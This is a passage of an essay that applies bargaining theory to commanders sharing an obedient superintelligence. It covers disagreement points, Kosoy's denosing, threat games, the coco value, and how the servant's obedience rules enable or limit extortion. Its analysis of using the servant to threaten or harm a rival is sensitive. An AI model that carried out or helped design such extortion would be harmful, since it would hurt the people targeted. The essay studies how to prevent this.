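Economists have tried to derive the disagreement point from the feasible set, so that the parties don't have to choose it. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, starts with two roommates who share the only available apartment in town and are negotiating over cleaning, cooking and music. If they can't agree, they still have to live together, and they don't know what pattern of behaviour they will fall into. Commanders who don't know what the superintelligence will do in a deadlock are in much the same position.

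Vartiainen's rule picks two feasible outcomes at once, a compromise s and a reference point r. Nash's four axioms, adapted to pairs of outcomes, leave only one such rule. It chooses s and r to maximise

(A's utility at s − A's utility at r) × (B's utility at s − B's utility at r)

where s must be at least as good as r for both. On a graph, this means finding the largest upright rectangle whose top right and bottom left corners are both feasible. The compromise s is then the ordinary Nash solution measured from r. The reference point r is the Nash solution of the same problem turned upside down, with s as its disagreement point.

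The proof is close to Nash's. Once the utilities are rescaled so that s is (1, 1) and r is (−1, −1), the feasible set fits inside a rectangle tilted by 45 degrees, with one side touching the set at s and the opposite side touching it at r. The rectangle is symmetric, so the axioms select s and r there. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, they also select s and r in the feasible set itself.

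Vartiainen also constructs a counterpart to Kalai-Smorodinsky. It uses the line from the point where each commander gets their worst possible utility to the point where each gets their best, and takes the highest and lowest feasible points on that line. Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2012), in *Bargaining with endogenous disagreement*, study an extended Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in more depth. They identify a large class of problems in which it gives a single answer and provide two sets of axioms for it.

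The servant's difficulty is deciding which policies belong in the feasible set. The table applies Vartiainen's two rules to A and B, with B's utility from everyone's death still at −5.

| Policies that count as feasible | A's share, extended Nash | A's share, extended Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient divisions, and lotteries among them | 75% | 62% |
| Also leaving the servant idle | 67% | 62% |
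| Also killing everyone | 99% | 89% |

In the first row, the extended Nash rule uses a reference point of (0.625, 0.375), a lottery that gives A the whole servant with probability 62.5%. In the last row, everyone's death is the worst outcome for both commanders, so both rules measure gains from there. A superintelligence could do worse things than kill everyone, and adding those outcomes to the options would push B's share closer to zero, the same problem Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had with their anti-utopia point. A and B no longer have to choose a disagreement point, but they now have a strong reason to dispute which atrocities count as options.

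Vartiainen complains that writers on arbitration rarely explain why anyone should carry out the chosen disagreement point if the talks fail. In Vartiainen's account, the parties narrow the problem to a choice between two outcomes, one of which is better for both. An earlier version of *Bargaining with endogenous disagreement* treats the disagreement outcome as what actually follows if the parties reject the compromise, while the later version also allows it to be only a reference point. A commander who can refuse the compromise will care about this difference, because a reference point that the servant won't carry out gives the commander no reason to accept.

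### Defaults that depend on who walks out

A default rule could also treat the commander who ends the talks differently from the one who stays. *Bargaining with nonanonymous disagreement* (Kıbrıs and Tapkı, 2010) analyses such cases by replacing the single disagreement point with a table that has one row of payoffs for each person who might end the talks. For example, if A walks out, the servant might give B half its effort and leave the rest idle, for payoffs of (0, 0.707). If B walks out, the servant might give that half to A instead, for payoffs of (0.5, 0).

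With the extra row, a bargaining rule can ensure that nobody loses when the servant discovers new options, as the egalitarian solution does, and also be independent of how each commander's utility is scaled, as the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are. Kıbrıs and Tapkı give a symmetric example, which they call the Cardinal Egalitarian rule. No reasonable rule can do both with a single disagreement point, because that point gives each commander's scale a zero but no unit. The extra row makes a unit available, since the gap between A's two breakdown payoffs can serve as A's unit, and the gap between B's as B's.

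That helps only if the commanders have already agreed on the table, which now sets both the fallback and the exchange rate between their utilities. In the sequel, *Bargaining With Nonanonymous Disagreement: Decomposable Rules*, Kıbrıs and Tapkı (2011) also found that the richer setting allows a very large number of new bargaining rules. Only a tiny fraction of these simply extend an ordinary rule, so the commanders would have more to disagree about.

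A punishment for walking out also encourages bad behaviour short of walking out. A could make insulting offers until B leaves, and then collect half the servant. The commanders could ask the servant to judge who was at fault, and it might be very good at this, but they would first have to agree on what counts as bad faith. If neither leaves, the talks continue, and the payoffs during the delay determine the outcome.

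### When the commanders disagree about fairness

Suppose A and B accept (0, 0) as the disagreement point, but A thinks the Nash solution is fair and B prefers Kalai-Smorodinsky. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (Van Damme, 1986) turns this kind of dispute into a game. Each player names a solution. If the two solutions give different outcomes, the referee removes every outcome that gives a player more than that player's own solution would. The referee then applies both solutions to the remaining outcomes and repeats the process.

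In the first round, A's solution, Nash, gives (0.667, 0.577) and B's, Kalai-Smorodinsky, gives (0.618, 0.618). The referee therefore caps A's utility at 0.667 and B's at 0.618. The Nash outcome is still available, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives A's demand stays the same. But Kalai-Smorodinsky depends on each player's best possible outcome, and the cap has lowered B's from 1 to 0.618. B's demand falls to 0.597, then to 0.587 in the next round, and keeps falling towards the 0.577 that Nash gave B at the start. B would have done no worse by naming Nash. For a large class of solutions, the only equilibrium is for both players to name Nash.

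Nash wins under van Damme's procedure because the referee shrinks the feasible set, and Nash is the solution that most such shrinking leaves unchanged. This does not make it the fairer solution. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* (2003) reports that the economist Youngsub Chun changed the procedure and got a game that only Kalai-Smorodinsky wins. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, found that van Damme's original procedure can produce wasteful outcomes, and proposed a modified one that supports the same conclusion. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, designed another game that favours Nash, which allows any number of players and does not limit which solutions they may name.

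Ordinary negotiation games also lead to different solutions. *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (Serrano, 2020) surveys dozens of attempts to derive bargaining solutions from explicit rules of negotiation. In one, alternating offers lead to the Nash solution when disagreement does the parties little harm and to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution when it does them a lot. In another, the result is Nash if the parties can't revise their claims during the negotiation and Kalai-Smorodinsky if they can revise all of them. Commanders who know these results would argue about the procedure instead of the solution.

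Disagreement about fairness can also prevent cooperation between well-intentioned AI systems. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of agents separately and then had them play together. In one game, two players each choose between Bach and Stravinsky. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Bach gives the larger total, Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, and a shared coin toss between the two maximises the Nash product. An agent that is fair by one of these standards can get nothing because its partner uses another.

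Separately trained agents cooperated well in games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In bargaining games, they did slightly worse when both had learned the same standard of fairness, and much worse when they had learned different ones. In a coin-collecting game, some agents mistook a partner's attempt at a more equal split for cheating and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a list of acceptable standards. An agent switched standards when it detected that its partner was merely following a different one, and punished only real cheating. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, agents then failed to coordinate only if their lists had no standard in common. But flexible agents get exploited. An agent that would accept either the largest total payoff or a more equal split ends up with the more equal split whenever its partner accepts nothing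 else.

A single superintelligence can't clash with itself in this way, but its commanders can still deadlock, and their negotiators would have the same weakness. If A will accept either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky, A gives way. A can foresee this, so A has a reason to arrive with a shorter list of acceptable solutions.

### Kosoy's two bargains

Kosoy's proposal takes everyone's death as the disagreement point for a first bargain, then uses that bargain to produce a better disagreement point for a second. Kosoy thinks this starting point is natural if humanity would otherwise build a superintelligence that kills everyone. This makes it a founding disagreement point based on a forecast that the race would be fatal.

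Bargaining directly from death as the disagreement point is a problem because people have wishes about each other. Suppose ten people hate Dave. Everyone gets utility 0 from death. The ten each get 0.6 from a good life in a world where Dave is fine and 1 from a good life in a world where he is miserable. Dave gets 1 from a good life and 0.1 from misery. A single Nash bargain gives an 87% chance that the servant makes Dave miserable, and Kalai-Smorodinsky gives a 31% chance.

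Kosoy therefore removes these wishes from the first bargain with a "denosing" operator, so called because it takes people's noses out of each other's business. Let xᵢ be everything that user i experiences, x₋ᵢ what all the other users experience, and y everything that matters to someone but that no user observes directly. If u is user i's utility function, the denosed version is

(Dᵢu)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = max over x′ of u(xᵢ, x′, y)

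where x′ ranges over all possible experiences of the other users. In words, the procedure evaluates each outcome as if everyone else's experiences were exactly what user i would like them to be. What really happens to the others then makes no difference to the score.

The users first bargain with these denosed utilities, with everyone's death as the disagreement point. The result is an outcome or a lottery over outcomes. The procedure then calculates this result's value to each user under their real utility function, which includes their wishes about other people. Those values become the disagreement point for a second bargain, which uses the real utilities.

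In the example, Dave's enemies care only about their own lives in the first bargain, so everyone gets a good life, worth 0.6 to each enemy and 1 to Dave. In the second bargain, Dave already has the best he can get and can refuse any change, so he is safe. The second bargain is still useful for other people. If Alice's private paradise contains something that revolts Bob, Bob's contains something that revolts Alice, and neither cares much about keeping theirs, they can agree to remove both.

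A commenter objected that some experiences contain other people. Suppose Carol wants to live through Dave's suffering in every detail, so that her experience would include a running copy of him. If the first bargain leaves the copy's fate to her, her disagreement utility already includes its suffering, and Dave can't bargain it away afterwards if she refuses. If the copy counts as Dave and gets what he wants, Carol may have to live through his happiest fantasies, which she would hate. Kosoy hoped that a more advanced theory could put the running of other users' minds out of scope, so that almost anything would satisfy Carol's wish, but that theory had an unsolved problem. The commenter also doubted that the theory would stop Carol from asking for Dave indirectly, for instance by asking for whoever fits a certain description.

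Another objection concerned people who don't exist yet. Kosoy counts only those alive when the AI launches, because the AI can identify them and the launch needs only their support. Future people get whatever protection the present ones want for them. Suppose 90% of users would share power with future people and 10% would do so only if their own power never shrank. The commenter worried that if the bargaining repeated, the 10% would end up with nearly all of the power. Kosoy replied that the bargain happens only once and that the 10% would keep roughly their 10%, which seemed acceptable in exchange for their support. The commenter came to think the objection mattered less than it had seemed.

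A more basic limit of Kosoy's procedure is that, although it protects people from spite and meddling, it doesn't help commanders who simply want the same resources. A wants galaxies and B wants a safe territory, and neither cares what the other experiences. Denosing therefore changes nothing, and they are left bargaining over effort from (0, −5), which gives A nearly everything. That result is already on the frontier, so the second bargain adds nothing.

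Kosoy suggested a stronger operator for users with extreme wishes, which also assumes that y is ideal. If A's galaxies belong to y, A would then be content with any outcome in the first bargain. But someone would have to decide which users it applies to, because if it applied to everyone, the first bargain would give no reason to prefer one y to another. The commenter pointed out that applying it to people who are too willing to let the bargain fail might silence altruists who fear that the future will contain terrible suffering.

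### Raising the floor step by step

The commanders could also start from a poor disagreement point and improve it together. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) presents a procedure for two people who favour different solutions. Each stage raises the disagreement point, which reaches the frontier in the limit.

In a simple version, A proposes the Nash outcome, (0.667, 0.577), and B proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome, (0.618, 0.618). B therefore thinks A should get at least 0.618, and A thinks B should get at least 0.577, so they tell the servant to treat (0.618, 0.577) as the new disagreement point. After this one step, both solutions give A 64.3% of the effort, and they differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

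But this version works only if both sides are reasonable. Suppose A always proposes that A should get everything, while B always proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the first round, B's proposal gives A 0.618 and A's proposal gives B nothing, so the new disagreement point is (0.618, 0). From there, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A more, and the next disagreement point is (0.854, 0). As the rounds continue, A eventually gets the whole servant.

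The alignment researcher who writes as Diffractor suggested a similar ratchet with a safeguard, in response to the worry that players who disagree about fairness will also disagree about how to settle that disagreement, and so on forever. Diffractor's players accept only ROSE points, a kind of solution explained in the section on threat-proof rules. A ROSE point gives each player at least the random-dictator value. When the players bargain over which ROSE point to aim for, this guarantee applies again, to a smaller dispute. The worst that Alice can then expect is much better than the worst she faced before, so the players can promise each other at least that much and repeat the process.

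Adding the random-dictator guarantee to the version for A and B greatly reduces what a commander can gain by overclaiming. If both commanders claim as much as the guarantee allows, the disagreement point follows the values of Soileau's repeated lotteries, and A ends up with 63% of the effort. If only A overclaims and B keeps proposing the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A still gains, but ends up with 69% of the effort instead of all of it.

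An obedient superintelligence suits this procedure well, because it can make each new floor the default rule as soon as the commanders agree on it, and neither can take the concession back. If they stop agreeing at the third step, they get the third floor, which wastes very little. Diffractor thought that stopping after about ten steps would be nearly as good as continuing indefinitely.

Diffractor had not proved that the process converges in general. With more than two players, it was unclear what ROSE points look like, whether they still guarantee the random-dictator value, and how a player could limit what several opponents get at once, as one can with a single opponent.

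The ratchet also needs a starting point. If the servant's last orders give half its effort to A and leave the rest idle, the first disagreement point is (0.5, 0), and if both commanders are greedy, A ends up with about 82% of the effort instead of 63%. To avoid this, B would have needed to object when the commanders gave those orders.

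## Can a commander still gain by threatening harm?

Under the default rules considered so far, A and B could argue over what the servant would do if negotiations failed, but neither could add to the other's losses. A commander who can arrange for the other to suffer if the talks fail gains bargaining power, because the prospect of harm lowers the victim's disagreement utility. Both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions then give the victim less of the servant, even if the harm never happens.

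### Nash's game of threats

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's theory to cases where each side chooses what it will do if the talks fail, which game theorists call *variable-threat bargaining*. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the edited record of a Nobel seminar, describes a two-stage game. Each side first commits itself to a threat, and the utilities that would result from carrying out both threats become the disagreement point. The two sides then bargain from that point and reach the Nash solution. If they fail to agree, they have to carry out their threats.

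Suppose the servant idles by default, which is worth 0 to each commander, but would obey an order from either of them to harm the other. The harm would lower the victim's utility by 1 and the attacker's by 0.1. A harm of 1 is severe enough that B would be indifferent between having no share of the servant and a fair coin toss between commanding all of it and suffering the harm. For A to be harmed this way, it must care about something besides galaxies, such as its members' own lives, because a movement with no galaxies could not otherwise become worse off.

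If only A makes the threat, the disagreement point is (−0.1, −1). The Nash product is then (1.1 − s²)(s + 1), where s is B's utility. Its derivative is zero when 3s² + 2s = 1.1, so the Nash solution moves from (0.667, 0.577) to (0.872, 0.358). This raises A's share of the effort from 67% to 87%. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, both commanders get the same fraction of their largest possible gain, so (x + 0.1)/1.1 = (s + 1)/2. The threat moves this solution from (0.618, 0.618) to (0.734, 0.516).

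B can make the same threat against A. The table gives the Nash solution for each combination.

| | B makes no threat | B threatens A |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | (0.667, 0.577) | (0.386, 0.784) |
| A threatens B | (0.872, 0.358) | (0.701, 0.547) |

Each commander does better by threatening, whatever the other does, so both threaten. The result is close to the one they would have reached without threats, but slightly better for A. The further both disagreement utilities fall by equal amounts, the closer the Nash solution gets to the outcome with the largest sum of utilities, which gives A 75% of the effort.

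All four outcomes in the table lie on the Pareto frontier, so any change of threat that helps one commander hurts the other. Kuhn and colleagues therefore call the choice of threats a strictly competitive game, even though the deal that follows benefits both commanders. With their best threats, A secures at least 0.701 and B at least 0.547, whatever the other does.

A threat can benefit the commander who makes it even if carrying it out would greatly harm them too. Near the original Nash solution, B gives up 0.87 units of utility for each unit A gains. A threat therefore helps A whenever carrying it out would lower B's utility by more than 0.87 times as much as A's. Threatening harm that would lower both utilities by 1 would raise A's share from 67% to 70%. The condition is slightly stricter under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, where the harm must lower B's utility by more than A's.

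### The coco value

When both sides can pay each other money, the threat game has a simple formula. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) explains it with two hot-dog sellers who choose each day between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Seller 1 earns $3 per customer and Seller 2 earns $1. If they go to the same place, they split the customers equally. Each cell gives Seller 1's profit, then Seller 2's.

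| | Seller 2 at airport | Seller 2 at beach |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 at airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Seller 1 at beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $400 between them. If Seller 1 had the beach and Seller 2 took the airport, they would earn $680.

The formula splits the game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. In the cooperative part, each seller receives half the sum of the two profits, so both want to maximize that sum, which gives them at most $340 each. In the competitive part, Seller 1 receives half the difference between the profits and Seller 2 loses the same amount. Seller 1 can guarantee at least $100 by going to the beach, and Seller 2 can hold Seller 1 to $100 by going there too.

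The *coco value* (for "cooperative-competitive") is the sum of the two parts. Seller 1 gets $340 + $100 = $440 and Seller 2 gets $340 − $100 = $240. To carry this out, Seller 1 sells at the beach, Seller 2 sells at the airport, and Seller 1 pays Seller 2 $160.

Nash's threat game gives the same answer. Both sellers threaten to go to the beach, which would earn them $300 and $100, and they divide the extra $280 equally. Whatever threats they choose, each gets half of the largest possible total profit, plus or minus half the difference between what they would earn if both carried out their threats. Threats can change only that difference, so one seller gains exactly what the other loses.

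Kalai and Kalai (2013) found in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that all the major solutions with variable threats give the same result when two people can make such payments. Without the payments, the solutions differ. If the sellers could only toss a coin for who gets the beach, the Nash solution from the same threats would be $420 and $140.

The coco value also assumes that the two sides are risk neutral and can make binding agreements. Two companies that share a servant for profit would fit this description quite well. A and B don't fit it, because B is risk averse and no currency is worth the same to a government and to a movement that wants galaxies. The effect of their threats has to be calculated with the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky formula instead.

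### A servant that obeys one commander's order to harm

Nash's theory needs someone to enforce the threats. Once talks have collapsed, A would lose 0.1 by hurting B and gain nothing. Nash wrote that executing a threat "will not be something A would want to do, just of itself". According to Kuhn and colleagues, the theory relies on an umpire who enforces commitments as well as contracts. Rival states have no umpire to force them to carry out their threats, which is a good reason to doubt that the theory describes them.

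An obedient servant could be that umpire. If it accepts an order from one commander to harm the other, A can tell it in advance to hurt B if the talks fail. The threat takes A little effort because the servant carries it out, and B has no defence.

Whether B should believe the threat depends on whether the servant lets A cancel the order. If A can cancel at any time, B can refuse to give in and expect A to cancel, since A would rather keep the 0.1. The threat is wholly credible only if the servant accepts orders that A cannot withdraw, or if A loses nothing by carrying out the harm. The servant's makers do not need to allow irrevocable orders from one commander, because agreements are binding as long as neither commander can cancel a joint order alone.

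A threat can still benefit the commander who makes it when it is only partly credible. If both commanders think there is a 50% chance that the servant would carry out the order, the disagreement point is (−0.05, −0.5), and the Nash solution gives A 80% of the effort. If they think the chance is 10%, A gets 70%.

Threats may also need less enforcement when the harm can build up over time. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) studied two players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, and found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem than in Nash's one-off game. A commander might have the servant make B's life a little worse each day until B settles. Doing so would set A back only slightly each day, and A could stop once there was a deal, without ever having to commit to one large act of revenge.

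Irrevocable orders create a further danger, which Nash's game leaves out. His players commit to what they will do if there is no agreement, but they remain free to accept any terms. Suppose A could irrevocably order the servant to harm B unless B accepts 1% of the effort. B would be better off accepting than suffering a harm of 1. Whoever gave such an order first would get almost everything, so both would hurry to be first. If they gave incompatible orders at the same moment, the servant would carry out both threats.

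Under this kind of obedience, bargaining power is the ability to hurt the other side with little harm to oneself, so it favours commanders who have little to lose. If A cared only about galaxies, B could not push A's utility below 0, and A would lose nothing by carrying out a threat against B. The disagreement point would be (0, −1), and A would get 89% of the effort. B is so easy to threaten because it cares about its citizens, which most people would count in its favour.

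### A servant that acts only on joint orders

If the servant ignores any order that only one commander has given, A cannot use the servant against B. Each commander's only threat is to withhold consent. The first stage of Nash's game disappears because neither commander has a choice of threats. The default rule alone then sets the disagreement point.

Refusing consent can still cause severe harm if the default rule is harsh. For example, if the servant stays idle until both commanders agree, A can hold out for a better deal while an epidemic spreads through B's territory. A hasn't ordered any harm, but B is under the same kind of pressure as if A had threatened it.

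A commander who can only withhold help usually has less leverage than one who can cause harm. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, discusses how well the future might go if people with different values bargain over it. They expect that, with the same resources, someone can usually exert more pressure by threatening a specific harm than by threatening to destroy or withhold something good. They add that the law today protects people far less against threats to withhold a great benefit than against threats to do harm.

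Under joint orders, a commander's bargaining power depends on how well it can tolerate the default rule and, if the servant idles during the talks, on whether it can wait longer than the other side. A commander gains nothing by being cruel or by inventing new weapons that only the servant could use. The commanders can also predict each side's power, because it depends on a rule they can read.

The same result follows if either commander can cancel the other's orders, since B would cancel an order to harm B. It also follows if the servant refuses to harm any commander but otherwise obeys each of them.

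### A servant whose effort the commanders divide

If the default is an equal split, A can threaten no more harm than half a servant can do. As long as neither half may interfere with the other, A cannot touch anything inside B's half.

A might still be able to hurt B, because people care about things outside their own territory. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals but Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. A rule against interference wouldn't stop her if the animals were hers.

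Without threats, A and B have nothing to bargain over at the equal split, which gives them utilities of (0.5, 0.707). If A threatens to spend a tenth of the servant's total effort on something that lowers B's utility by 0.2, the disagreement point becomes (0.4, 0.507) and the Nash solution becomes (0.581, 0.647). B therefore gives A 8% of the servant's effort so that A won't waste 10% of it on the threat.

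The threat works only because A can hurt B efficiently. At the equal split, the same diversion of effort would have to lower B's utility by more than 0.071 for A to gain. If it lowered B's utility by less, A's willingness to waste its own half would weaken A's position. If A could keep hurting B at the higher rate with its entire half, the Nash solution would give A 76% of the effort. Dividing the superintelligence's effort therefore limits extortion but does not prevent it.

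Each commander's power here depends on the good or harm they can do with their share. B could protect itself by using some of its half for defence, but defence can't stop every harm, and it would do little to prevent harm to the animals.

### Threats that go around the servant

Commanders could also make threats that don't depend on the servant's obedience. The most serious is a threat to damage the servant. If B could wreck it and leave both commanders with nothing, B could replace any default rule with a disagreement point of (0, 0).

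How much a threat to wreck the servant matters depends on the default. If the servant idles by default and idling is worth nothing to either side, the threat adds no pressure. If the default is to obey the last orders, with half the effort going to A and the rest idle, B gets nothing and so loses nothing by wrecking the servant. B's threat lowers A's share under the Nash solution from 83% to 67%. If the default is an equal split, A gains by threatening sabotage, and A's share rises from 50% to 67%. So the default rule fully determines the disagreement point only if the servant can defend itself against every commander.

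By assumption, a finished servant outmatches everyone and could stop the sabotage. It needs instructions to stop sabotage even during a deadlock, because a servant that idles completely would not defend itself. The risk of sabotage is greatest early on, while the servant still depends on human workers.

B could also threaten to hurt itself or to let its own people suffer. This would have no effect on a movement that cares only about galaxies, but it could work on a commander who cared about B's citizens. A protective servant could prevent much of this harm, but B would then no longer be in charge of its own affairs, and many people would object to a servant that overruled their choices about their own lives. A rule that protects each commander only from the other would leave the kinder commander exposed to this threat.

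Refusing to cooperate is the hardest threat for a servant to cancel, because a protective servant would leave people free to say no. It is also the mildest threat, because a commander who withholds a secret or the free support of their citizens takes away only what cooperation would have added. That loss can be large if the other side badly wants what is withheld, but it leaves no one worse off than if the two had never met.

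A protective rule has to define harm, which is difficult when the threat concerns something the victim merely cares about. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an objective line may be very hard to draw, since legal systems forbid blackmail and extortion but still allow threats that destroy a great deal of value. If A says it will fill a galaxy with something B finds revolting, the servant would need to know whether A wants this for its own sake or only to get more out of B.

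### The incentive to prepare threats

If threats raise a commander's share, commanders have a reason to spend resources on developing worse threats. Diffractor raises this objection to the coco value in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. Suppose you discover an action that makes no difference to you but that your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid. The coco value lets you demand an extra $500. Diffractor concludes that people who bargained this way would keep inventing nastier ways to hurt each other just to improve their bargaining position.

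Suppose Seller 1 in the hot-dog example learns how to do $1,000 of damage to Seller 2 at no cost. Seller 1's guaranteed value in the competitive part rises from $100 to $600, and the coco value becomes $940 for Seller 1 and −$260 for Seller 2. Seller 2 now pays more in protection money than the whole business brings in. Kalai and Kalai take it as an axiom that an additional strategy never lowers a player's value, so learning a new way to do damage can never leave Seller 1 worse off.

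How much a commander gains by preparing threats depends on the bargaining rule. The next table shows A's share of the effort if only A can threaten and carrying out the threat would harm A a tenth as much as it would harm B.

| Harm to B | Cost to A | A's share under Nash | A's share under Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67% | 62% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 87% | 73% |
| 10 | 1 | 99% | 88% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.7% | 92% |

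Under both rules, each extra unit of harm adds less to A's share than the one before. Kalai-Smorodinsky protects B better at every level of harm. At the worst harm in the table, B keeps a utility of 0.28 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 0.05 under Nash. A threat lowers the point from which B's gains are measured, but it also raises B's largest possible gain, and Kalai-Smorodinsky gives B a fraction of that gain.

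This difference could decide whether the commanders arm at all. Suppose that before the talks, each can give up 0.15 in utility to acquire a weapon. Using it would reduce the other commander's utility by 1 and the user's own by 0.1. The 0.15 is lost whether or not they reach a deal. Under the Nash solution, arming raises a commander's utility from the bargain by at least 0.189, whatever the other does. This is more than the 0.15 lost, so both arm. They end up with (0.551, 0.397) after subtracting the 0.15 from each, and both would have done better if neither had armed.

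Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a commander gains at most 0.132 by arming. That is too little to justify arming, so neither does, and each gets 0.618. If both did arm, their threats would cancel exactly.

That is an argument for Kalai-Smorodinsky, but it doesn't hold for every kind of threat. The two rules reward a threat equally if the commanders are risk neutral and the threat only takes away something the victim would otherwise have kept, so that neither falls below 0. If arming lowered a commander's payoff by 0.05 instead of 0.15, both commanders would arm under either rule. A servant that privately advised its commanders could make that loss very small, because A could just ask it what B fears most. The commanders may want to forbid such questions before either of them asks one.

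### Threats by groups of commanders

With three or more commanders, some of them might threaten to make a separate deal. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra 2024, Brown University working paper) extends the Nash solution to this case. It defines a group's threat as a division that the group's members could obtain by leaving. This definition does not cover what would happen to those left behind, so the threat is closer to a threat to leave than to a threat to harm others.

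A group *blocks* a proposed agreement if it has a threat that gives every member more. Ray and Vohra's solution maximises the usual product of gains over the individual disagreement utilities, but only among agreements that no group blocks. The individual disagreement utilities always affect the result, because the formula subtracts them. A group's threat acts as a constraint, so it affects the result only if the group would otherwise walk out. This is similar to the outside-option principle for two bargainers.

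In Ray and Vohra's example, three people can produce 1 unit together, the first two can produce 0.8 without the third, and no other group can produce anything. Without the pair's threat, each person would get a third. If the pair could threaten any division of its 0.8, the solution would be (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

Ray and Vohra think this gives the pair too much freedom. If the pair left, its members would have to bargain with each other, and the Nash solution would give them 0.4 each, so this is their only credible threat. To stop the walkout, the group of three only needs to give 0.4 to one of them, who then has no reason to leave. The solution is therefore either (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.4, 0.3).

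Subtracting the threat would make (0.4, 0.4, 0) the disagreement point. The three would then divide the remaining 0.2 equally, and the third person would get 0.07 instead of 0.3. The method also matters when the pair is weaker. If the first two could produce only 0.6 without the third, they would get 0.3 each by leaving. An equal division among three already gives them more, so their threat would not affect the outcome.

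Ray and Vohra derive this result from Nash's axioms and a new one, the *expansion axiom*. Suppose only two agreements are possible, no group blocks either, and the solution includes the first. Under the axiom, there is some way to scale up everyone's payoffs, without changing the threats, that keeps the first in the solution. Without group threats, the axiom follows from scale invariance.

The axiom rules out solutions that subtract a group's average threat. In a three-person example, the possible agreements are (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4), and the average threat of the first two people is worth 1 to each of them. After subtracting it, the products are 2 × 2 × 1 and 1 × 1 × 4, so the agreements tie. But if all the payoffs grow, by any factors, the second agreement always has the larger product, so the rule breaks the axiom. It seems odd that a principle about ties settles such a large question,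 and Ray and Vohra leave readers to judge whether the principle is reasonable.

The servant's rule for whom to obey determines which groups can make threats. If it requires unanimous orders, no two commanders can take control of it from the third, and only individual disagreement utilities matter. If it obeys any two of the three, every pair can produce the full 1 unit. Ray and Vohra's solution then gives two of the commanders half each and the third nothing, but it doesn't determine which two.

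Walkouts can also prevent the agreement that would be best for the group. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) consider three identical countries that can each reduce pollution for everyone's benefit. In one choice of units, each gets 3.46 if all three cooperate. A country that leaves gets 3.50, because the other two still find it worthwhile to cooperate and this cleans its air too. Full cooperation produces the most in total, but not enough to give every country 3.50, so it breaks down. Something similar could happen if two commanders could still direct the servant after a third left, and much of what it did for them also helped the third.

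### When someone carries out a threat

In Nash's theory, nobody carries out a threat, because the two sides always reach a deal. Real bargainers might fail to reach one because they misjudge what the other side will accept, or refuse on principle to give in to extortion. An obedient superintelligence makes such failures more harmful, since it would carry out an order that a human subordinate might refuse.

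MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a small number of executed threats could destroy much of the future's value. In their example, people use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats. If good and bad things of equal size cancel out, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value, 1 from the good those resources could have produced and 1 from the harm they do instead. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much, the harm amounts to 100 points against the remaining 99 points of good, and the future's overall value is negative.

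The conclusion depends heavily on how one weighs good against bad. It is strongest for moral views that give suffering much more weight than happiness, or that put a limit on how good the future can be but none on how bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could also hold if creating very bad things took far fewer resources than creating equally good ones.

The 1% is an assumption, and they don't estimate how often people would carry out threats. They say they haven't looked deeply into the subject and that there is little public writing on it, partly because researchers worry that spreading knowledge about threats could make threats more common.

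Extortion can do damage even if every victim gives in. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people with the best moral views may be the least willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to less scrupulous people. In the first table above, B gets 0.358 if it refuses to threaten A and 0.547 if it threatens in return.

They conclude that it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. They mostly consider a world in which many groups control their own resources, so preventing threats would mean policing all of them. Prevention is easier when the commanders share one superintelligence. If it acts only on joint orders and protects everyone during a deadlock, no commander can use it to carry out a threat, and it can stop most of the harm a commander might try to do without it.

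## Can a bargaining rule remove the reward for threats?

If threats never improved the terms of a bargain, a commander who isn't cruel would have no reason to make them. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor objects that the coco value's fallback is a plan one commander chose only because the other hates it and will make concessions to avoid it. If talks sometimes failed, the first commander would have to carry out a plan they never wanted for its own sake, and would soon wish they had picked another.

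Diffractor traces the problem to one axiom behind the coco value, that an extra option never makes a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If the car is given a wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time, so the extra option leaves the driver worse off. The opponent has good reason to give way to a driver who can't swerve, but that reason doesn't apply to a driver who can swerve and refuses to.

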